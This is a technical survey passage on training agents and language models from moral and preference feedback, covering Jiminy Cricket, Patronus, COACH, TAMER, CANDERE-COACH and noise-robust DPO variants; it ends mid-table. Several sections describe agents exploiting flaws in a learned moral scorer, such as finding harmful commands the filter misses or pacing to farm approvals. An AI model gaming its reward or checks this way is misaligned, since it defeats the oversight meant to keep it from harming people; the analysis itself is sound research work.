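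### Personal values and moral profiles

The scorer in Jiminy Cricket applies the same moral standard to every user. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Human-guided Morality Awareness Learning (HuMAL), which learns a particular person's values from a small amount of feedback during play. In tests on the Jiminy Cricket games with simulated and real people, HuMAL improved game performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and it adapted to different personal values.

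HuMAL uses real feedback, so it tests learning from people better than the milk experiment does. But a player who doesn't mind theft would presumably train an agent that steals, so adapting to personal values is an advantage only if those values are acceptable to the others affected.

Sagar, in *Patronus*, lets the designer set the values directly. MFT Patronus is based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a matching vice, such as harm for care. The agent changes its Q-values by

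Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × sum of w × (vice − virtue) over the five foundations

where vice and virtue are each 0 or 1, and the five weights w add up to 1. Sagar took the weights for a liberal, a moderate and a conservative profile from survey data on Americans. Care has a weight of 0.262 in the liberal profile and 0.195 in the conservative one, so an act that is only harmful costs the liberal agent 2.6 points and the conservative agent 2.0. These are prices rather than bans. They make the act about 14 and 7 times less likely.

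Sagar trained the agents on five of the games. Vice here means the number of vices per percentage point of the game completed, averaged over the five foundations.

| Agent | Share of game completed | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 6.55% | 0.09 |
| Jiminy Cricket's learned scorer | 5.00% | 0.10 |
| Patronus, equal weights | 6.29% | 0.03 |
| Patronus, liberal | 6.43% | 0.03 |
| Patronus, moderate | 6.35% | 0.03 |
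| Patronus, conservative | 5.82% | 0.04 |

Patronus has much better information than the learned scorer, which it seems to beat easily. The games' source code already marks the moral events, and a language model sorted these into the five foundations, so Patronus only has to identify what kind of wrong an act is, not whether it is wrong. That makes it closer to the perfect scorer than to the learned one. The learned scorer also did relatively badly on these five games in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced immorality by only 16%.

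The profiles had small effects. The liberal agent accumulated the least harm (0.79) and the conservative agent the most (0.88), as their weights would suggest. However, 63.5% of all labels were for harm, while loyalty and authority had 0.7% each and sanctity 0.1%, so the agents had few chances to differ on those three foundations.

Sagar checked 150 of the language model's judgements and fully agreed with 70.7%, but considered 19.3% entirely wrong. One repeated mistake affected training. In the game *Enchanter*, a warning stops players who try to enter a dangerous area. The language model labelled this as care, so the agent got a bonus for heading into danger. The moderate agent exploited this most. Leaving out *Enchanter* reduced the agents' virtue scores to almost nothing, though the reduction in vice remained.

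### Is a moral scorer a reward model?

Jiminy Cricket's scorer predicts human verdicts, as a reward model does. In the version that subtracts 0.5 from the reward, the scorer also supplies part of the reward signal, so it is clearly a reward model for the moral part of the task. The rest of the reward comes from the game.

When the agent instead subtracts 10 from the Q-value, the scorer works more like the filter that GitHub Copilot used to withhold suggestions. Although the agent isn't trained to get high scores from the scorer, it still looks for the most rewarding commands that the scorer lets through, so it will tend to find harmful commands that the scorer misses. If "steal the lamp" triggers a flag and "take the lamp" doesn't, the agent will learn to take the lamp. This is also the main weakness of a reward model. *Enchanter* shows that mistaken bonuses can cause problems too.

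The label counts of Griffith and colleagues are harder to classify, but they are not a reward model. They only record verdicts on actions that people have judged and don't predict verdicts on others, so an agent can't exploit them in states nobody has labelled. However, people must label every state that matters, and even a 6 by 6 version of Frogger had 33,360 states. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the rule, objected that counting labels in effect converts them into values, which the researchers claim to avoid. The reviewer has a point, since the counts can be rewritten as additions to the Q-values.

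### A language model in place of the human judge

A language model can judge any number of states. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used one to correct agents in versions of Wu and Lin's milk and rescue tasks. They first trained an agent on the task alone, then continued training with a reward from the language model and a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This second stage has no task reward, so only the penalty keeps the robot fetching the milk.

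The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answers five times, as a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results), a deontologist (who judges them by moral rules), a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a social justice ethicist. Each answer gives a probability for every available action. A method from sensor fusion, which engineers use to combine readings from several instruments, merges the five answers into one set of probabilities, which becomes the reward.

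On an 8 by 8 grid with 11 babies, the robot learned to comfort crying babies and avoid sleeping ones almost perfectly. It did better than a robot trained on simulated human feedback, but slightly worse than one with a hand-written reward. In the rescue task, the car with the hand-written reward got 400 points per rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and it changed lanes and collided far too often. The car trained by the language model rescued fewer people but balanced the goals better. It still rescued more than the car trained on simulated human feedback, which averaged about ten rescues and four collisions.

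The language model greatly reduces random noise. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so it should give nearly the same answer to the same question each time. Using a model also avoids the errors people make when they get bored or press the wrong button.

GPT-4o-mini's errors, however, are repeatable, so the correction for random flips doesn't apply. It sometimes identified that a sleeping baby was to the right and that disturbing it would be wrong, but still chose to go right because that led closer to the milk, even when going up would have led just as close. The larger GPT-4o reasoned better about such positions, and newer models would probably avoid this mistake.

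A moral bias is harder to detect than a navigation error. When the researchers told the model to behave as a moral agent, without naming a theory, the robot disturbed more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones. The designers' wording therefore affects the verdicts. The designers also specified in the prompt that moving onto a sleeping baby's square wakes it and moving onto a crying baby's square calms it, so they had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

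All five answers come from the same model, so they can share a bias that using five theories doesn't remove. The merging method can strengthen this bias. Its last step, Dempster's rule, treats the sources as independent and, for answers of this kind, multiplies their probabilities. If all five answers give one action 60% and the only alternative 40%, the merged probability of the first action is 88%. This increase would be reasonable if the answers were independent, but they aren't.

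The method also gives less weight to answers that conflict with the rest. This makes sense when the conflict comes from error, as with a faulty sensor, but a moral theory may conflict with the others because it includes a consideration they leave out. If only the care ethicist objects to an action, the objection counts for less because nobody else raised it.

Dubey and colleagues have not yet compared the agents' decisions with real people's judgements, because their human baseline was also synthetic. They propose asking users to rate the decisions and ethicists to check the reasoning. For now, they recommend the method for routine, low-stakes work such as helping in a kitchen. They also recommend it as a way to start training before feedback from several human evaluators replaces the language model.

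## Approve and disapprove signals used directly as a gradient

The agents in the milk room and the text games had a task reward, and human judgement only corrected how they did the task. A trainer can also teach the whole task through approval and disapproval, as with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that uses each verdict directly in the policy gradient. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues based COACH on an experiment about how people judge a learner (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

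### Judging an action against what the agent already does

The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise). The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, it walked through the green squares, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

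| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average verdict on the detour's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse usually praised the same step, while the others usually criticised it. A learner designed for one fixed judgement per action would treat these responses as inconsistent, even though each trainer may have been consistently rewarding improvement.

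The advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), has the same property. V(s) is the average Q-value of the policy's actions in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Suppose the phone assistant's three drafts have Q-values of 0 for the invented headache, 0.5 for the vague apology and 1 for the truth. While the assistant nearly always invents a headache, V is about 0, so the apology's advantage is about +0.5. Once it nearly always tells the truth, V is about 1, so the apology's advantage is about −0.5.

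Real trainers' feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet the trainers who watched such a dog were the most critical. They may have been comparing its route with the one they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

### A verdict in place of the advantage

COACH makes this update after a verdict v:

θ ← θ + α v ∇ log π(a | s)

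This update is the policy gradient with the verdict v in place of G − b. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum if the verdicts equal the advantage on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduces Deep COACH, a version for neural networks, and notes that a plain +1 or −1 gives only the direction of the update.

Treating approval as an ordinary reward can cause strange behaviour. If a robot gets +1 for each step towards the milk and 0 for each step away, it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by fetching the milk, because the approvals end once it has the milk. Earlier researchers had observed such loops. COACH avoids them if each approval or disapproval affects only the action it was given for.

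However, people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a robot may have acted many times by then. COACH therefore credits a verdict to an action slightly in the past and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. Because this treats the verdict as a consequence of those earlier actions too, the algorithm needs a discount rate.

The original COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns 4 now and 10 later, while going right earns 10 now. Right is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH still goes left. The paper's variant, E-COACH, discounts later verdicts and provably converges whether trainers score immediate results, right and wrong actions, or improvements. The proofs assume error-free verdicts, and the one for right and wrong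 actions also assumes a task that never ends, so that proof doesn't rule out the pacing robot.

### TAMER predicts the verdict instead

TAMER, an older method, learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argue that the agent doesn't need to look further ahead, because an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. COACH has no such predictor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes TAMER as replacing the reward and COACH as acting on the gradient.

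A predictor trained on only a few verdicts can work well. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play the puzzle game Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other learning methods that Knox and Stone list cleared at most five lines by then, though some cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

But learning to predict rewards can also make a robot less likely to repeat an action after it is praised. Suppose a TAMER robot predicts a reward of 3 for staying still, because its trainer once pressed the reward button many times in a row, and 2 for moving forward. It stays, and the trainer presses the button once. The reward of 1 is below the prediction, so an update with a step size of 0.6 lowers the prediction to 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) = 1.8. This is less than 2, so the robot now moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a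 real robot. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

The researchers also taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the test shows what COACH can do with an expert trainer.

### The cost of random flips

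Flipping verdicts at random with probability e reduces the average recorded verdict on a good action from 1 to m = 1 − 2e and shrinks COACH's average update by the same factor. With 40% flips, the average update is a fifth of its full size but still points in the right direction, and the decision threshold stays at 0.5.

Individual verdicts have a variance of 1 − m², so the number needed to distinguish their average from zero is proportional to (1 − m²)/m². The table shows how many verdicts on one kind of action are needed to put the average three standard errors above zero, where a wrong sign is very unlikely.

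| Flip rate | Average verdict, m | (1 − m²)/m² | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.78 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 5.25 | 47 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 24 | 216 |

Learning with 40% of verdicts flipped therefore takes about 43 times as many verdicts as learning with 10% flipped. The reward correction from the helpline example doesn't help here, because with equal flip rates it turns +1 and −1 into +1/(1 − 2e) and −1/(1 − 2e), which only makes each step larger.

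*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) derives the same factor for language models when all the verdicts on a group of answers flip together. A Qwen model learning to write Python scored 89% without flips, about 2 points less at a 30% flip rate and much less at 40%. This fits the steep rise in the table, since the training runs had a fixed length. However, automatic tests supplied the verdicts, and the researchers flipped them at random.

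People tend to err towards praise. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm, half of which were clear failures. On average, people gave 1.7 positive verdicts for each negative one, or 2.65 when the robot had a cute face, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

A constant surplus of praise cancels out of COACH's average update, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The update keeps its direction as long as the error rates for good and bad actions add up to less than 1, the same condition that Rad and colleagues found for language models. But both results hold only on average. If the agent starts with a bad action and the trainer approves it out of kindness, the agent may take a long time to try anything else.

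### Filtering and reversing suspect verdicts

Few trainers will give 216 verdicts on every kind of action. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, instead try to catch flipped verdicts before they reach the policy. Their method works as follows, here with a batch of 100 verdicts and a flip rate of 30%:

1. The designers train a classifier on a few verdicts they know to be correct. It estimates the probability that a given action in a given state deserves approval.
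2. The agent acts, and the trainer judges some of its actions. The agent stores these verdicts and later draws a batch of 100.
3. The classifier computes a loss for each verdict, −ln of the probability it gave that verdict. If it put approval at 95%, an approval has a loss of 0.05 and a disapproval a loss of 3.0.
4. The agent keeps the 70 verdicts with the lowest loss and sets the other 30 aside.
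5. It reverses the most suspect of those 30 and discards the rest. The experiments used a relabelling rate of 0.6. If this refers to the verdicts set aside, the agent reverses 18 and discards 12.
6. The policy makes a COACH update with the remaining 88 verdicts, and the classifier trains on them too.

The classifier can spot a flip that COACH would miss, because it compares each verdict with what it has learned from similar situations.

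### Three control tasks

The researchers tested the method on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Door Key (finding a key and unlocking a door). The trainer was a program that approved an action only if it matched an expert policy's choice. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the program's judgements at random and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

With unlimited verdicts, plain Deep COACH still learned Cart Pole when 40% of them were flipped, though slowly, which matches the arithmetic. With only 1,000 verdicts, it did much worse and eventually lost some of what it had learned. The agent trains on stored verdicts repeatedly, and replaying a flipped verdict repeats the error instead of averaging it out.

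To make the main comparison fair, Li and colleagues gave Deep COACH as many clean verdicts as CANDERE-COACH's classifier received. One version of Deep COACH received them for states the agent visited, and the other started with the classifier's own clean set. With 30% of verdicts flipped, CANDERE-COACH beat both versions on all three tasks and was the only method to reach 200 points in Lunar Lander, which counts as success. At 40% it still did best but fell short of 200. At 20% it had little advantage on the two easier tasks.

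The researchers also removed or weakened parts of the method:

- Without reversing any verdicts, the agent failed at Lunar Lander.
- If the classifier stopped learning after its initial training, it got worse at spotting flips as the agent reached new states. With continued training, about 95% of the verdicts it passed on in Cart Pole were correct, at a flip rate of 30%.
- A clean set of 12 examples was enough to beat the baselines in Door Key, 20 to 25 in Cart Pole and 150 in Lunar Lander. If the clean set itself contained errors, the method coped with 10% or 20% flips but began to struggle at 30%.

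A poor filter can be worse than none. When verdicts were unlimited but the clean set was too small, CANDERE-COACH performed very badly, while plain Deep COACH, which has no filter, eventually learned the task.

The clean sets also contained more information than ordinary verdicts. For each sampled state, the expert program supplied the best action, and the researchers marked all the others as wrong. The study had no baseline agent that takes the action the classifier rates highest, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy verdicts added.

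### Moral verdicts and the filter

The method assumes that designers know the flip rate, that it is the same for every verdict and never changes, and that each action in each state has one correct verdict. These assumptions suit a scripted trainer in Cart Pole much better than people judging moral questions.

In one of the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answers about 7% of the time overall, but much more often on hard pairs. Suppose 7 of 100 verdicts are flipped and the designers assume a rate of 20%. The agent sets aside 20 verdicts, reverses 12 of them and discards the other 8. In the best case, the 12 include all seven errors and five correct verdicts, so 5 of the remaining 92 verdicts are wrong, and the error rate falls only from 7% to about 5.4%.

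Sincere disagreement causes a more serious problem. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of white lies and 40 disapprove, and nobody makes a mistake. If the designers mistake this split for a 40% flip rate, the filter keeps 60 verdicts, reverses 24 and discards 16. The outcome then depends on who labelled the clean set:

| Clean set's view of white lies | Approvals used | Disapprovals used |
|---|---|---|
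| No filter | 60 | 40 |
| Approves | 84 | 0 |
| Disapproves | 20 | 64 |

The same 100 verdicts can therefore train opposite policies. The filter removes every sign of the minority view if the clean set matches the majority, but overrides the majority's verdicts if the clean set matches the minority. The classifier then trains on the altered verdicts, which reinforces whichever view it started with. Plain COACH would also follow the majority, but the stored verdicts would still show designers that people were divided.

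A less drastic way to handle uncertain verdicts is to learn less from them. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) asks language models to compare the same situations several times, trains a scoring model on the answers, and uses the difference between two situations' scores as the reward. When the answers split evenly, the scores become equal and the reward is zero. For moral questions, this would leave the agent without guidance where people are undecided, so a designer could pass those cases to a human. The method wouldn't detect a bias that all the answers share.

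The filter also conflicts with the observation behind COACH. If people approve of the vague apology while the assistant is lying and disapprove of it once the assistant becomes honest, both verdicts are right when given. A classifier trained on the early approvals would treat the later disapprovals as flips and reverse some of them.

CANDERE-COACH is only partly free of a reward model, because its classifier predicts human verdicts. In the example with 30% flips, no person gave 18 of the 88 verdicts used, or about a fifth. With 40% flips, no person gave 24 of the 84. If the agent finds a bad action that the classifier predicts people will approve of, people's objections to it are the verdicts the classifier is most likely to reverse.

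### Unequal errors and real trainers

Li and colleagues left unequal flip rates and a study with people to future work. Others have since addressed parts of this. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates the flip rate from a clean 5% of the data, so designers don't need to know it in advance, but the method trains a full reward model.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) allows for the fact that a judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting work can differ. The judge is a vision-language model that decides from the final screenshot whether an agent operating desktop software has completed its task. Sumyk and Kosovan measured both error rates on a separate set of tasks, then corrected the reward instead of filtering verdicts. This raised success rates on three benchmarks by an average of 5.1 percentage points over uncorrected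 rewards.

It isn't clear why the correction helped. The correction subtracts the false-acceptance rate from each reward and divides the result by a constant. For agents trained on a single operating system, both numbers are fixed, so on average the correction changes the size of the updates but not their direction. The gain may therefore come from larger steps or from chance.

Real trainers may also change their standards over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who had each scored agents for 5 to 10 minutes per game in bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking behaviour. The researchers suspect that people first reward any sensible attempt and later expect results, though careless scoring could produce the same pattern.

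They solve this by comparing only behaviour from the same five seconds, because a person's standard changes little in that time, and by treating nearly equal scores as ties. They train a reward model for each person on these comparisons, then combine the models by voting. The agents did better than those trained on the raw scores and, in the harder games, better than those trained on rewards written by experts.

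Simulated trainers may be a reasonable substitute for people on simple tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), agents trained on ratings from eight people performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, although people often rated equally successful attempts differently. That task, moving a robot arm to a target, has an agreed measure of success, which most moral questions lack.

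## Direct preference optimization with wrong and divided judgements

COACH needs new verdicts throughout training, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) uses stored comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the objective that developers otherwise maximize with a reward model. The derivation also shows what happens when people disagree.

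### From the penalized objective to a loss

The usual three-stage route ends by maximizing the average reward minus β times the distance from the reference policy. (Papers on DPO write the price of distance as β rather than τ.) The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the distance between π and π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the distance is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. Therefore π* is the best policy.

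Each response's probability therefore starts at its reference value and rises or falls according to its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The predicted chance that people choose A over B becomes

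P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = β ln [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln [π(B) / π_ref(B)]

The DPO loss for one comparison is the negative natural log of the probability that this formula gives to the choice people made. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. Developers need only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the two stored responses, so they don't have to train a second model or generate new text.

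One training step on a comparison is

θ ← θ + αβ (1 − P) [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

where P is now the chance given to the recorded choice. The square brackets contain the same direction as in a policy gradient, once for the chosen response and once, reversed, for the rejected one. The factor 1 − P makes the step large when the policy gets the comparison wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make a language model degenerate.

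The same factor amplifies errors in the verdicts. If the policy already gives the right choice a 95% chance, a correct verdict has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95, so one flipped verdict moves the policy as far as 19 correct ones.

### The implicit reward

The implicit reward of a response is β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. If β is 0.1 and training raises a response's probability from 10% to 40%, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. If training makes a response less likely, its implicit reward is negative.

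Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this expression can match any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore represent any reward function that a separate model could learn, up to that constant. It also still assumes that everyone's choices come from a single reward function, which is doubtful for moral questions.

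### How β turns a split into a policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell his sister that her husband is having an affair. Response A advises telling her, and response B advises staying out of it. For simplicity, assume these are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a 50% probability. Many people compare the two, and 80% prefer A.

The average loss is lowest when P is 80%, which means that exp(m) is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the reference policy is even, m is just β times the logarithm of the odds between A and B. So

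π(A) / π(B) = 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the odds are four to one and the chatbot gives each answer as often as people preferred it. If β is 0.1, the odds are 4^10 to one, or about a million to one. The table shows the chance that the chatbot advises telling the sister.

| People who prefer A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
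| 80% | 99.9999% | 94% | 80% | 67% |

In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5. For this dilemma, those values would give odds from about a trillion to one down to 1.3 to one. In their larger experiments, they hardly tuned β. That is reasonable for summarizing forum posts, but here β determines whether the model ever gives the advice that a fifth of people prefer.

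Near-certainty is sometimes justified. If A is the better advice and the 20% misjudged it, there is no reason to give one user in five the worse answer. Near-certainty is harder to defend if the 20% hold a considered view, because a chatbot advises far more people than any one friend does.

Setting β to 1 reproduces the split in people's judgements only if the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, so it isn't a neutral solution either. If the reference policy chose B 90% of the time, β = 1 would give A only a 31% chance, although 80% of people prefer it. With the same reference policy and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A would be above 100,000 to one.

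A reward model would not prevent this near-certainty. Trained on the same verdicts, it would score A higher than B by ln 4, or 1.39 points. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty would then multiply the odds of A over B by exp(1.39 / 0.1), again about a million. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so the near-certainty comes from β and the Bradley–Terry formula.

Real training seldom reaches this optimum. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the recorded preference is 100% for one response. The loss then keeps falling as the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one grow, whatever the value of β. Developers rely on similar prompts to average out the judgements, and on stopping training early enough.

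A variant called IPO, also from 2023, limits the log-odds by penalizing the squared gap between them and a fixed target of 1/(2β), so going beyond the target does not reduce the loss. With β at 0.1, the optimal odds under IPO are about 20 to one for the 80% split and 148 to one for unanimous verdicts.

### Adding wrong labels

If 10% of the verdicts are flipped, the recorded share for A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. At β = 0.1, the odds of A fall from about a million to about 35,000 to one, which no user would notice. At β = 1, the chance of A falls from 80% to 74%.

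If there are plenty of verdicts on each question, random flips don't change which answer wins. They do more damage in practice because a large network can memorize individual wrong verdicts. Liang, Chen and colleagues (*ROPO*, 2024) flipped 20% of the verdicts in a collection of summaries and trained the language model Mistral-7B on it with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones 57% of the time after one pass through the data, but only 49% after three.

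Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss to deal with this. They differ in what they do with honest disagreement.

### Smoothing the labels or correcting the loss

Label smoothing treats every recorded verdict as only probably right. With a smoothing rate of 10%, the loss is 0.9 times the usual loss plus 0.1 times the loss for the opposite choice. This keeps the policy from becoming too confident, since the update reverses once P exceeds 90%. But it doesn't undo flips. In the example, where 10% of verdicts are already flipped, smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 10% at random, and the learned preference for A drops from 74% to 69%.

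Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

[ (1 − e) × (loss for the recorded choice) − e × (loss for the opposite choice) ] / (1 − 2e)

When e is the true flip rate, this loss equals the clean loss on average, as with the corrected rewards on the helpline. The learned preference returns to 80%. Training again needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data.

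Designers must supply the flip rate e, and they may mistake disagreement for error. Suppose nobody made an error, but the designers treat the 20% who prefer B as flips and set e to 0.2. The corrected share for A is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 100%, so the minority's preference disappears whatever the value of β.

### Putting the flips into the formula

Another group of methods keeps the policy's prediction unchanged and adds a model of the errors, using the helpline's formula for the chance of a recorded approval. Training then maximizes the probability of the recorded verdicts. A verdict that strongly contradicts the policy has little effect on training, because a flip is the more likely explanation. The methods differ mainly in whether they use one value of e for the whole collection, one for each comparison or one for each person.

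*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single error rate, e, for all judgements and calls the method unbiased DPO. It assumes that every pair has a definite right answer, so any split in the verdicts must be error. Under that assumption, it proves that overestimating e does no harm, which helps because the true rate is unknown. But overestimating e does a good deal of harm on a question that divides people. If 74% of recorded verdicts favour A, any assumed rate of 26% or more makes the learned preference for A 100%.

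*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison. A small logistic regression predicts the rate from the length of the responses, how improbable their wording is, and the policy's implicit rewards. Using separate rates fits the finding from the kidney surveys that people change their answers mostly on hard pairs. If the predicted rate is above 50%, training reverses the verdict. Xu and colleagues attribute flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering, and treat the choice a person meant to make as valid even if others would choose differently. However, the regression has access only to the recorded verdict, not the intended choice, so it could count an unusual opinion as a flip.

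Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability, which is 1 minus that person's flip rate. The method alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each verdict is correct, from the annotator's reliability and the policy's current prediction.
2. It trains the policy with these probabilities as weights, and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average for their verdicts.

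If an annotator with 90% reliability prefers B when the policy predicts that only 20% of people would, the estimated probability that the verdict is correct is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%. If the annotator sided with a predicted 20% minority on every question, full updates would lower the reliability to 69%, then 36%, then 12%. Once a person's reliability is below 50%, their vote for B counts as evidence for A.

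Few people disagree with the majority about everything, so real annotators' reliabilities would fall much less. RE-PO is still useful for finding careless annotators, but it is risky to apply to those who disagree on principle. Cao and colleagues assume that each pair has a correct preference that every annotator is trying to report.

### Following the majority

ROPO adds a term to the loss equal to 1 − P, the probability the policy gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. Minimising this term alone makes the policy certain of the choice that most verdicts favour. Flipped verdicts therefore don't affect the result unless they change the majority, but even a 51% majority makes the policy certain.

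Liang and colleagues recognize the problem and keep a smaller share of the ordinary DPO loss, because its softer optimum might prevent "discrimination against minorities". But in their main experiments the extra term has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss, so the protection is slight. At the optimum of the combined loss, an 80% preference becomes about 98% and a 55% preference about 79%, before β has any effect.

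The method also discards the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss. To replace some of them, it pairs an original response with a new one from the model and labels the original as better. In one test, 60% of the comparisons with the highest loss had flipped verdicts and the other 40% had unaltered ones. When the researchers ranked comparisons by the DPO loss instead, 34% had flipped verdicts. Liang and colleagues say the filter might, for example, remove a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because of one wrong label.

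Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that when people compare two generated images, one may be more beautiful and the other more accurate, so a single verdict hides a conflict between two standards. Their method first trains a model on pairs where the standards agree, then uses that model to label the conflicting pairs. Applied to moral questions, this method would settle hard cases using what the model learned from easy ones, but as in the example of the kidney patients, easy cases reveal little about how people make trade-offs.

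### Caution where people disagree

DPO-PRO, by Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, doesn't try to work out which verdicts are wrong. It takes the share q of people who prefer A and assumes that the true share could be somewhat different. Training then uses the least favourable share within a range:

q ± √(ρ q (1 − q))

ρ sets the width of the range, and the share moves against the policy's current preference unless the verdict is unanimous, in which case it stays the same. If ρ is 0.04 and the policy favours A, an 80% share for A becomes 72%. At β = 0.1, that lowers the odds of A from about a million to one to about 13,000 to one. At the same ρ, if the split is closer than about 60 to 40, the range includes an even split and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds.

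This is probably the best of these rules for moral questions, because the policy becomes less certain when the public is divided. Kim and colleagues count subjectivity and inconsistency as noise that more data won't remove. The method still needs the share of judgements that favour each option in a pair, which can come from several annotators or from a language model's repeated answers. With only one judgement per pair, it is identical to DPO.

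The table compares the methods on the dilemma when 10% of verdicts are flipped and 74% of recorded verdicts favour A. It assumes unlimited verdicts and, for ROPO, uses the loss without the filter.

| Method | Learned preference for A | Odds at β = 0.1 | Does it treat disagreement as error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 35,000 to 1 | No, as a smaller difference in reward |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 69% | 3,300 to 1 | No, it doubts all verdicts equally |
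| Corrected loss, 10% | 80% | 1 million to 1 | Only as much as the assumed flip rate |
| RE-PO, all annotators 90% reliable | 80% | 1 million to 1 | Yes, if the same people keep dissenting |
| Unbiased DPO, assumed rate 30% | 100% | No limit | Yes |
| ROPO | 97% | Over 200 trillion to 1 | Mostly |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.04 | 65% | 540 to 1 | It treats it as a reason for caution |

Even DPO-PRO leaves only one user in 540 with the minority's advice, so β matters more than the choice of repair.

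### Tests with flipped verdicts

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier judged the 10,000 comparisons used for training, and the researchers flipped 40% of its verdicts. The same classifier scored the results. After 1,000 training steps, DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, matching DPO without flips. The researchers had removed all pairs that the classifier scored almost equally, so every comparison had a clear right answer.

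Wang and colleagues compared more methods on newer models. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. Each number is how often GPT-5 rated the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
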